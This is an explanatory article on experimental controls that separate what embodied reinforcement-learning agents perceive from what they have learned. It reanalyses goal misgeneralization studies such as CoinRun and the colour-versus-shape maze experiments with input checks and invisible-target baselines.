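# Controls for hidden observations when testing what embodied agents have learned

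## What an agent sees, what it knows, and why tests confuse the two

An embodied agent perceives a physical or simulated world through sensors and acts in it over many steps. Household robots are embodied agents, and so are programs that play video games from the pixels on the screen. Researchers test what such agents have learned. They might test whether an agent pursues the goal its designers intended, or whether it has object permanence, the understanding that an object continues to exist while out of sight. These tests score behaviour, which depends both on what the agent has learned and on the information its sensors provided, which is often much less than the person running the test can see. Controls for hidden observations are experimental checks that separate these two influences.

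Testers need controls for hidden observations because an agent's behavior may not show whether it ignored an object or failed to detect it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The agent may have learned to run right regardless of the coin. That would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. But the CoinRun agent's path alone does not rule out that it would have taken the coin if it had detected it. More varied training would address the first problem, whereas a sharper image might be enough to fix the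 second.

### States, observations and histories

The usual mathematical model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into AI. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact notation for it.

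The state sₜ is everything that is true of the environment at step t, whether or not the agent can sense it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated laboratory modelled on animal-behaviour experiments, whose state includes the position and velocity of every object and the contacts between them. An observation function Φ turns the state into the observation oₜ, the data the agent receives, such as a 64 by 64 pixel image. The history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) lists the observations so far and the agent's actions between them. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | hₜ) that it takes action a after history hₜ. The policy does not take the state as an input, so the state can influence the agent only through the history.

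If an agent has received exactly the same history h in two worlds, one with a reward behind the left wall and one with the reward behind the right wall, its policy π(a | h) gives each possible next action the same probability in both. If the action it takes then leads to the same observation in both worlds, the histories still match and the argument applies again at the next step. It stops applying only when an action leads to different observations, for instance when the agent walks round a wall and looks. The argument doesn't depend on how π came about, so more training or a perfect grasp of object permanence would make no difference.

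When a tester applies this, the history has to include everything the agent received. An Animal-AI agent may receive its own speed and global position as well as an image, so matching images are not enough. Many agents use less than the full history. The CoinRun agents, for example, were feedforward networks, which carry nothing over from earlier steps. Such an agent can't tell two states apart if its current observations of them are the same. Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021), in *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, call such states observationally indistinguishable.

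Suppose a tester hides a reward in one of 12 holes, chosen uniformly at random, and gives the agent no clue. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent tries hole i first. Its chance of finding the reward on the first try is p₁ × 1/12 + p₂ × 1/12 + … + p₁₂ × 1/12, which equals 1/12 because the pᵢ add up to 1. An agent that fully understands hidden objects therefore has the same chance of success as one that always runs to hole 3.

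After the first look, agents can differ in what they have seen and how they search. An agent that never rechecks an empty hole needs 6.5 looks on average to find the reward, while one that picks a hole at random each time needs 12. Later choices can therefore show whether an agent keeps track of where it has searched, but not whether it would have tracked the reward.

Conversely, if an agent reliably scores well above 1 in 12, some clue must have reached it. One short run isn't enough to establish this, because blind guessing finds the reward three or more times in about 7% of 12-trial runs. The inference also depends on the tester choosing the hole uniformly at random. If the tester favours hole 3, an agent that habitually runs there can beat 1 in 12 without any clue.

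### Never shown, shown then hidden, in view but unused

The target is the object or place the agent has to find. How to interpret a failure to reach it depends on what the agent's history contained.

If the target was never shown, nothing in the history points to it, so a wrong first choice is not evidence about what the agent understands. Not going to look for the target might still count as a failure, but of a different ability.

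If the target was shown and then hidden, information about it is in the history but no longer in the current observation, so memory and object permanence can affect the score. Bolander and colleagues make a related distinction between explicit knowledge, which covers what an agent will directly observe, and implicit knowledge, which also includes what it can infer from the history of earlier actions.

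A target can also be in view while the agent acts as if it were not there. The agent may fail to recognise the target, have no use for it, or be unable to reach it. This case can be hard to separate from one in which the target is hidden. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line and concluded that the agents learned to detect it through a particular colour channel, which depended on the random seed. An agent that relies on the green channel may miss a red line that is obvious to a person, because the line is in the image but not in the channel the agent learned to use.

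Battleship, a game in which a player fires at a grid to sink ships, illustrates all three cases. Tao and colleagues compare versions of it on a 5 by 5 grid. In the hardest version, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has already fired. A second version displays every past hit and miss, and a third also displays the ships. An agent with a good memory should be able to score as well in the hardest version as it could in the second. It often cannot match the score of an agent that sees the ships, because their positions were never in its history.

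### How information gets lost

Occlusion usually means that one object blocks the view of another. For testing it helps to use the word more broadly, for any way in which relevant information in the state fails to reach the observation:

- Geometry and field of view: an Animal-AI agent has a first-person camera, and opaque walls, ramps and tunnels block it.
- Resolution: in the maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied, shrinking the image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 made line-shaped goals invisible about 50% of the time and gems about 20%.
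- Colour channel: a yellow line on a black background appears in the red and green channels and is absent from the blue one.
- Screen overlays: an inventory or status bar can cover part of the scene, or add a false object, as when one of Langosco and colleagues' agents chased the keys in its own inventory display.
- Darkness: Animal-AI has "lights out" periods that replace every pixel with zero.

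People who run the tests can see much more than the agent can. Animal-AI gives human players a 1200 by 800 pixel display and lets researchers view the whole arena from above. A learning agent gets only the first-person view, with a camera image that can be as small as 4 by 4 pixels. A reward that is visible from above may never have appeared in the agent's input, and an observer can easily forget this while watching the agent fail.

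### Four readings of a result

An agent can pass or fail a test whether or not it has the knowledge being tested. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that allows all four combinations. A reward disappears behind one of three walls, and the agent must understand that the reward still exists, remember which wall hides it, and get there over ramps.

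An agent that does all of this succeeds by using its understanding of hidden objects, but an agent that habitually circles every wall it meets also succeeds, without any such understanding. Agents can also fail for different reasons. One may understand where the reward is but get stuck on a ramp, while another may give up as soon as the reward disappears. As Burden and colleagues point out, one cannot tell from a failure alone which of the required abilities was missing.

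A raw score can rank an agent that knows nothing about the reward above one that tracks it perfectly. In a hypothetical test, the agent that tracks the reward reaches its chosen wall in only 3 of 10 attempts, so it scores 30%. The other agent navigates perfectly and tries one of three walls at random, so it scores 33%.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when a situation calls on that knowledge. Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that research on machines has neglected it. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows English grammar. When psychologists showed infants objects that floated without support, the infants stared longer, as if the sight violated an expectation.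 Yet babies drop their toys without apparent concern and seem surprised by peek-a-boo, which might suggest that they know nothing about gravity or hidden objects. Poor motor control may have kept their knowledge of gravity from showing in how they handled toys.

Firestone argues that limits on input can hide a competence. Human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre and blurry at the edges, while a digital image may be equally sharp throughout, so a person and a machine viewing the same scene may process different images. He says differences in success at the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition built on the Animal-AI Environment, will be hard to interpret unless researchers account for such limits. Among other things, he proposes placing machine-like limits on people. For a navigation test, that could mean showing human players the agent's 64 by 64 pixel image.

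Without a step like that, researchers may set the human standard too high. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) calls scoring nonhumans against an exaggerated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation." In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons.

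One objection is that if an agent's defender can blame every failure on some obstacle, the claim that the agent has the ability is untestable. Firestone notes that the theoretical status of the distinction is still under debate and does not try to settle it. The objection seems right about an ability that would not show itself under any conditions, and nobody should credit an agent with one of those. It has much less force against a claim that names the obstacle. For example, "This agent tracks hidden rewards, but the image was too coarse for it to see this one" predicts that a sharper image will raise the score. If the score stays the same, the coarse image can no longer be used to excuse the failure.

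Firestone's own cases work this way. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. His failure was stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack a competence for language, because signing does not require a human vocal tract.

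Firestone interprets a failure of image-recognition networks the same way. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, where people need six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Because the images were simple and there were only two possible answers, there are few superficial explanations for the failure. Firestone concedes that a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability in the networks or in Nim.

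### The logic of a control

A control applies the same reasoning to a test of an embodied agent. The tester changes what is visible, holds the rest fixed, and states in advance what each explanation predicts. With the 12 holes, the tester can drop the reward behind a screen, or let the agent watch the drop and then cover every hole, or leave the reward in view throughout. The layout, the distances, the time limit and the random choice of hole stay the same. The predictions for the agent's first choice are then:

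| Explanation | Never shown | Shown, then hidden | In view throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the reward and keeps track of it | 1 in 12 | high | high |
| Sees the reward but loses it once it disappears | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 | high |
| Cannot see the reward, or has no interest in it | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 |
| Picks up a clue the tester overlooked | high | high | high |
| Can hardly reach any hole | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

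No single column separates all five explanations. A high score in the middle column could mean that the agent tracks the reward or that it uses a clue the tester overlooked, and running the version with the screen separates the two. An agent that cannot see the reward and one that does not care about it share a row, as in the coin problem. Making the reward larger in the agent's image should raise the score only if the agent had been unable to see it. Even the results in the top row do not prove memory, because an agent could get them by continuing to face the hole where the reward vanished and then walking straight ahead. Turning the agent round before it can move would expose this.

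It is hard to change what an agent sees while holding everything else fixed. Tao and colleagues studied simulated walking tasks in which the designers hide either positions or velocities from the agent. Unexpectedly, agents with the full state usually did worse, because only the agents with less information had recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Network size also affected the scores. A tester who changes visibility and the agent's design together cannot tell which of the two produced the result.

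Stating the predictions beforehand matters because a tester can explain almost any low score afterwards by saying that the agent forgot, never saw the reward, or did not want it. A tester who has committed to the table's predictions can attribute a 1-in-12 score in the middle column to the agent losing track of the reward only if the score in the right-hand column is high.

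## Checking that the object appears in the agent's input

The right-hand column of that table requires the reward to be in view throughout. Testers often judge this from their own, sharper view. In the input check, the tester instead looks for the object in the numbers that the agent received. In simulation, this needs no retraining. The check exposed a flaw in a well-known maze experiment that seemed to show that an agent gave more weight to colour than to shape.

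### The procedure

The check has five steps:

1. Save the exact array that the agent receives, after all shrinking, cropping and rescaling. A screen recording won't do, because it may come from an earlier and sharper stage.
2. Render each test scene twice, once with the object and once without it, keeping everything else the same.
3. Subtract one array from the other and count the changed pixels in each colour channel.
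4. Repeat this over many scenes and report how often the object is absent, meaning that no pixel changed in any channel.
5. Sort the agent's test episodes by whether its input contained the object, and report the scores separately.

A 64 by 64 colour image consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, one for each pixel in each of the red, green and blue channels. Each number usually runs from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Let x(i, j, c) be the brightness of pixel (i, j) in channel c with the object present, and x′(i, j, c) the brightness without it. For each channel c, the tester counts the pixels where |x(i, j, c) − x′(i, j, c)| > τ. In a noise-free simulator, the threshold τ can be zero. With a real camera, the tester can photograph the same unchanged scene several times and set τ just above the largest difference between those photographs.

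Counting by channel matters because the background determines which channels show the object. Suppose a pure yellow line covers three pixels. On a black background, three pixels differ from the background in red, three in green and none in blue. On a white background, three differ in blue and none in red or green, because yellow is white without the blue.

The size of the change is also worth reporting. Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels a side reduces each 8-by-8 block to one pixel. If the software keeps one pixel from each block, a thin line can fall between the kept pixels and vanish. If it averages each block, four bright red pixels in an otherwise black block become one pixel with a red value of about 16 out of 255. The count would include that pixel, but the agent might not be able to make much use of it.

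Rendering a scene without the object can change more than the object's own pixels. In some simulators, deleting an object shifts the sequence of random numbers, so the second image shows a different maze and thousands of pixels change. In a three-dimensional scene, the object's shadow disappears along with it, so a few changed pixels may come from the shadow rather than the object. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of Atari games built for easy modification, has switches that could help. In its version of Space Invaders, separate switches erase the left, middle and right bunkers from the screen. Another switch removes the bunkers and neutralises enemy fire. That switch would be a poor choice for comparing whole episodes, because it changes the game as well as the picture.

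If the agent sees the whole maze from above, one pair of images per level may be enough. An agent with a first-person camera needs a pair at every step, because the object can enter and leave its view. If the agent has memory, an object that appeared at step 5 and was gone by step 20 counts as a target that was shown and then hidden.

### A maze agent that seemed to prefer colour

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes adapted from Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line at a random place in the maze. In the test, they replaced this line with two objects, a yellow gem that matched its colour and a red line that matched its shape.

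The agent took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The researchers excluded only episodes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. They interpreted the result as a preference for colour over shape. If the designers had wanted an agent that seeks lines, this would be goal misgeneralization.

An earlier version of the work used different objects. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it almost always went to the star.

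Both experiments assume that the agent had a choice. If only the gem was in its input, going to the gem is little evidence of whether it prefers colour to shape. A damaged input can also cause a different kind of failure. In slides for a 2022 conference, Langosco and colleagues distinguished goal misgeneralization from capability failure, where an agent's skills do not carry over to the new situation. They illustrated capability failure with an agent whose images they had corrupted by changing the contrast, and included a picture of what that agent saw.

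### What the maze agent could see

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the maze result, they noticed that objects were disappearing. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the software shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels. In the largest mazes, this left each square 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 random levels, about 50% of lines and about 20% of gems were invisible. The objects that remained visible consisted of one to four coloured pixels.

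The pictures of the objects had faults too. The gem was a slightly different shade of yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. These faults would probably bias the agent against the gem, since they make the gem a worse match for the training colour and the red line a better one.

The missing lines may also have affected what the agent learned during training. An agent that often can't see its goal has a reason to learn a search routine. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest it might learn to head for a yellow line when it can see one, and to do something like "follow the left wall" in levels where the line is missing. Its route to the gem in a test level might then come from the search routine.

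They concluded that the flaw made the original result relatively weak. How weak depends on how often an agent with no preference would take the gem.

### How much the flaw matters

The measured rates of visibility are 80% of levels for the gem and 50% for the line. If the visibility of each is independent of the other, both are visible in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of levels, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in 10%.

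Four hypothetical agents would take the gem first at these rates:

| Agent | Both visible (40% of levels) | Only gem visible (40%) | Only line visible (10%) | Neither visible (10%) | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, goes to whatever it sees | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 65% |
| Seeks yellow, does not recognise red lines | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Prefers yellow, settles for a red line | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 85% |
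| Prefers lines, settles for a gem | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 45% |

The 50% entries outside the top row are based on the assumption that an agent with nothing to aim for is equally likely to reach either object first. The indifferent agent's total is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65.

So an agent that does not care about colour or shape would appear to prefer the gem, because the gem is easier to see. Comparing the 89% with an even split would therefore overstate the evidence, but 89% is still well above the 65% expected from an indifferent agent. Over 102 episodes, the indifferent agent should take about 66 gems, give or take 5, whereas 89% is about 91 gems. The agent that seeks yellow and does not recognise red lines should take about 92.

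The independence assumption is probably false, because a large maze shrinks both objects at once, but the indifferent agent's 65% doesn't depend on it. The agent scores 50% whenever it sees both objects or neither, so its total depends only on how much more common gem-only levels are than line-only levels. That difference is always 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points, however the two kinds of visibility overlap, so the agent scores 50 + 30/2 = 65%. For it to score 89%, the gem would have to be visible 78 percentage points more often than the line. The 90% figure doesn't depend on the overlap either, but the 85% and 45% figures do.

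The illustration leaves out blocked routes. Langosco and colleagues dropped episodes in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, but not those in which the gem blocked the way to the line, where an agent heading for the line would touch the gem first. This raises the gem's share, but it could raise an indifferent agent's share from 65% to 89% on its own only if each object blocked the other in about 40% of mazes.

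The flaw therefore weakens the original inference but does not overturn it. The agent was very likely drawn to something about the gem. The pooled rate of 89% is not enough to tell whether the agent ignored red lines or ranked them below yellow gems, because 102 episodes are too few to distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 85%.

Splitting the results by visibility would have helped with both problems. In the 41 or so episodes where the agent could see both objects, an indifferent agent should take the gem half of the time, while either yellow-seeking agent should take it every time. The two yellow-seeking agents can be told apart only in the line-only levels, and 102 episodes would contain about ten of those. To find out whether the agent can recognise a red line at all, a tester would have to generate more of these levels deliberately.

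### Repeating the experiment with visible objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek split the old results and then rebuilt the test so that both objects were always visible. They used only 5 by 5 mazes, in which each square is about 13 pixels wide in the agent's image. They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours, with each colour channel set to either 0 or 255, so that a yellow gem was exactly the same colour as a yellow line. They changed the maze generator to avoid dead ends, so that neither object could block the only route to the other. Reaching either object ended the episode.

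The smaller mazes also cut training time per agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. That made it practical to train 100 agents to reach a yellow line, each with a different random seed, a number that determined the network's starting weights and the training levels. Every agent then played the same 1,000 levels, none of which it had seen in training.

The researchers measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent averaged 4 steps and a randomly moving agent averaged 96, so a high average would show that an agent had lost its skill. They measured preference separately, by which object the agent reached first. They counted reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference, because an agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible one about 20% of the time.

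The first agent trained in the new mazes still chose the yellow gem over the red line. Most of the 100 agents did too, without losing skill. Several others reached their goals just as efficiently but preferred neither object.

This rules out poor resolution as an explanation for the choice, at least in the small mazes, but it doesn't show whether the agents were choosing by colour in the way a person would. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A tester who had used only a green line might have concluded that many of these agents prefer shape.

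### An object can be missing from one channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the colour channel, red or green, through which each agent learned to find the yellow line. The training reward favours neither channel. An agent that relies on green misses a red line on a black background, so the yellow gem stands out. A green line, however, is as bright as the gem in that channel and has the shape the agent knows from training. An agent that relies on red misses the green line instead, while the red line is as bright as the gem.

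The per-channel count would reveal this difference, but a count over the whole image would not. On a black background, the red line changes many pixels, but only in the red channel.

If the choice of channel were arbitrary, red and green lines should do about equally well against the gem, but in the first set of mazes the red line did worse. The researchers suspected the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. On grey backgrounds, where every line is visible in all three channels, the difference disappeared, although more agents lost some of their skill.

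The agents trained on black backgrounds then chose between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If channels explain the original result, agents that favour green lines over red ones should also favour the yellow gem over the red line, and they tended to. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

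One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to prefer the line's shape and, less strongly, the color green.

Another of their results fits the explanation badly. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, a yellow line looks the same as the training line, so an agent that uses only that channel and knows the shape should choose the line, but about half of the agents went for the gem. The researchers say they do not know how to explain this.

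The original claim is therefore better reworded than withdrawn. Agents trained on a yellow line usually choose a yellow gem over a red line, even when both are clearly visible. But this preference seems to depend largely on which channel each agent happened to use, and retraining with a different seed can change it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also warn that their simplified mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything more general.

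Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a different maze, where shape tended to influence agents' choices more than colour did. The agents saw the 8 by 8 maze as an image of 128 by 128 pixels, with 16 by 16 pixels for each square. The training goals came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents on either one goal or two goals in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. A cross was the most influential feature and black was the least. Black may have had little influence because the maze walls were also black.

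The comparison doesn't show that agents prefer shape once they can see it properly, because the two teams also used different networks, objects and training tasks. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so any single agent's behaviour could be an accident of that seed, although a pattern across more than a hundred agents is less likely to be. Together, the two studies do show that agents trained on images don't always prefer colour.

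### When the agent mistakes a display for the world

An agent's input can also contain something that looks like an object but is not in the world. This happened in Keys and Chests, another maze game that Koch and colleagues adapted from Procgen. The agent picks up keys, uses each one to open a chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. The keys it is carrying appear in an inventory display in the top right corner of the image.

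During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display instead of opening the remaining chests.

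Those episodes are hard to classify. They fit the researchers' description of an agent that has come to pursue keys for their own sake, but the agent failed to open the remaining chests partly because it confused a picture of a key with a key in the maze. A tester who counted only unopened chests would attribute the whole failure to the agent's goal.

The with-and-without comparison can detect such an overlay if the tester also applies it to the inventory display. Rendering the frame with an empty inventory and then with a full one shows which pixels the display uses. The tester can then move the display to another corner and see whether the agent follows it. Moving the display is better than blanking it, because an agent without memory may have no other indication that it is carrying a key.

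*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a rebuilt version of Keys and Chests in which the observation encodes all the relevant information about the level and its current state. This rules out failures caused by missing information, but the agent could still confuse a carried key with a loose one if the observation doesn't mark them differently.

### Pixels that the agent does not use

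The input check gives much stronger evidence when it finds no sign of the object than when it finds some. If the object changes no part of the agent's input, the agent can respond to it only from memory. Even if the object changes some pixels, the agent may not use them.

CoinRun, the platform game in which an agent ran past a coin, seems to be an example. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

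That is evidence about the critic, and the actor's behavior need not match the critic's values. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A coin that doesn't change the critic's values could therefore still affect the agent's moves.

A tester can examine the actor more directly by feeding it both images of a pair from the input check and seeing whether the coin changes the probability of any move. If it doesn't, the agent is ignoring the coin in that scene, even though the coin is in its input.

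If the probabilities do change, the agent is using the pixels, but not necessarily as the tester expects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a red line on a black background, then gave them a choice between a red line and a blue or green one. Some agents reached the red line first more than 80% of the time. A simple preference for red should produce a lower rate, given how often agents step on the other object by accident. These agents seemed to be steering around the blue and green lines, possibly because they mistook them for walls.

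## Measuring what an agent would score if the target were invisible

An agent can also reach a target without using the target's pixels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and runs right, past obstacles and enemies. If a tester moves the coin to a random place, it will often lie on the agent's route, so an agent that ignores it will still sometimes run into it. These accidental hits raise the score, so a tester who uses the score to measure how well the agent pursues coins will overrate the agent. The invisible-target baseline shows how much of the score could come from accidents.

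To measure this score, the tester leaves the target in the world but hides it from the agent. In a simulator, this usually means switching off the code that draws the coin and keeping the code that detects contact with it. The agent then plays the same levels, with the coins in the same places, and the tester counts how often the agent touches one.

The best baseline is the agent under test itself. A different agent might die sooner or jump more often, and so touch a different number of coins for reasons unrelated to seeing them. Even the same agent may change its habits when the coin is hidden. If every training level showed a coin, a level without a visible coin is unfamiliar and might make the agent hesitate. The tester can check for this by comparing how often the agent dies or gets stuck with the coin visible and with it hidden.

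### Correcting a score for accidental hits

Let p be the agent's score with the target visible and b its score with the target invisible. Suppose the agent goes for the target in a fraction k of episodes and always gets there, and in all other episodes it behaves as if the target were invisible. Then

p = k + (1 − k) × b, which gives k = (p − b) / (1 − b).

If an agent finds the coin in 60% of levels and would find an invisible one in 50%, its corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 20%. An agent that does no better than it would with an invisible coin gets 0.

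The formula assumes that an agent pursuing the target never fails. If some levels are too hard, the 1 in the denominator should be a lower ceiling c, the best possible score for an agent pursuing the target, which gives k = (p − b) / (c − b). In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) rescaled scores this way for an agent that earns rewards by chopping trees. They set 0 at the average return of an agent that moves at random and 1 at that of an agent that always goes for trees. Trained agents can also supply the ceiling. In the gridworlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, some test levels have no solution, so the best return to expect is that of agents trained entirely on levels of the test kind.

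The formula also assumes that accidents are as common in the episodes where the agent ignores the target as they are overall. This fails if an agent goes for coins only when they are close to its path. If half of all coins lie directly on the route and the other half are far from it, an agent that pursues and collects every coin on the route and no others scores 50%. Its baseline is also 50%, so the formula gives it 0. k is therefore better treated as a rescaled score than as a literal count of episodes in which the agent pursued the coin. It can be negative if the agent avoids the target or if seeing it disrupts the agent's movements.

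### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. They counted an episode as goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level. They counted deaths and getting stuck separately, as capability failures, and measured those on levels like those used in training.

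They also calculated how often a policy would capture the coin if it acted as though the coin were invisible. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the moved coin less often than this baseline predicts, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. But seeing the coin in an unfamiliar place could also have made the agent die more often, which would lower the count of misses because runs that end in death don't count as goal misgeneralization. Counting captures, deaths and time-outs on the same test levels, with the coin visible and then hidden, would show which of these happened.

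Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a recurrent network. They trained with ten random seeds and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. When they made the coin invisible, the agents earned nearly the same reward as before. Because the same agents played both versions, a difference in skill between agents can't have hidden an effect of seeing the coin. This result is the clearest evidence that an agent trained with the coin always at the end picks up moved coins almost entirely by accident.

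Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and randomising more reduced it further. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about an earlier version of the work, read its chart as showing a threefold drop at 2% and noticed that capability failures became more common as the share of random coins rose. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and this was enough for their agents to collect coins anywhere.

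The 2% result does not establish a general threshold. Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, and their maze experiments were less encouraging. In those experiments, a mouse had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a larger region around that corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

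*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested smaller shares of training levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one. It used three gridworlds, with levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture. In a maze with cheese usually in one corner, and in the rebuilt Keys and Chests, agents pursued the wrong goal until these levels made up about 10% of training. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough for agents to pursue the right goal. The agents received a 15 by 15 grid of yes-or-no values in several channels instead of a shrunken picture, so blurred images can't explain the failures.

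The same researchers found that agents needed fewer of these levels if the training method replayed levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. The most capable version, which had access to the best possible score for each level, worked at every nonzero share of these levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. This suggests that the share of informative levels matters largely because it determines how often the agent trains on them.

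### A baseline that was not an invisible coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report exact scores in *CoinRun*, so the correction can be applied to them. They trained a standard agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for their baseline. The corrected score is (0.5913 − 0.5550) / (1 − 0.5550) = 0.0363 / 0.4450, or about 8%.

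They were mainly interested in ACE, a proprietary method that works out several possible goals from the training data and unrewarded images of the new levels. One version pursued the average of two candidate goals. In the other, a person chose the right goal from two pictures.

| Agent | Found the coin | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 8% |
| ACE, average of two goals | 65.42% | 22% |
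| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.70% | 36% |

The 8% is only as reliable as the baseline, a simple policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The baseline did not try to avoid enemies or lava. The standard agent had learned to avoid both, so it probably survived longer and had more chances to run into the coin. Armstrong and colleagues say that this alone could plausibly account for the difference of 3.63 percentage points. Chance is a much less likely explanation, because the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 points if the baseline also ran on 50,000 levels.

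The corrected score drops to 5% if the standard agent would have found an invisible coin in 57% of levels, and to zero if it would have found one in 59.13%. A ceiling below 100% raises the corrected score, which is 10.5% with the original baseline and a ceiling of 90%. The true figure is probably small, but we can't conclude from these numbers that it is 8%.

The choice of baseline matters even more for comparisons between agents. Armstrong and colleagues report that the better version of ACE beat the baseline by 16.20 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63, a ratio of more than four. Dividing both improvements by 0.4450 leaves that ratio unchanged, but with a baseline of 58% they would be 13.70 and 1.13 points, a ratio of about twelve. Their baseline also differs from the one Langosco and colleagues used, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

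Armstrong and colleagues supported their interpretation of the standard agent by observing its behavior. In one level, it ran past the coin and jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin still visible behind it. An agent pursuing coins would have turned back, as the ACE agent did in the same situation.

### Invisible objects in the maze

When an agent chooses between two objects, the baseline is how often it steps on an invisible object first while heading for a visible one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek set their threshold for a full preference at 80% because an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time. Their tests used a black gem on a black background as an invisible object.

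With a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 80%, the corrected score is (p − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2). An agent that reaches the gem first in 65% of levels scores 0.45 / 0.6 = 75%, as expected if it headed for the gem in three quarters of levels and for the line in the rest. The 20% floor came from an agent that walked efficiently to its goal. An agent that wanders will step on more objects by accident, so the same floor and ceiling would not suit an agent that has lost its skill.

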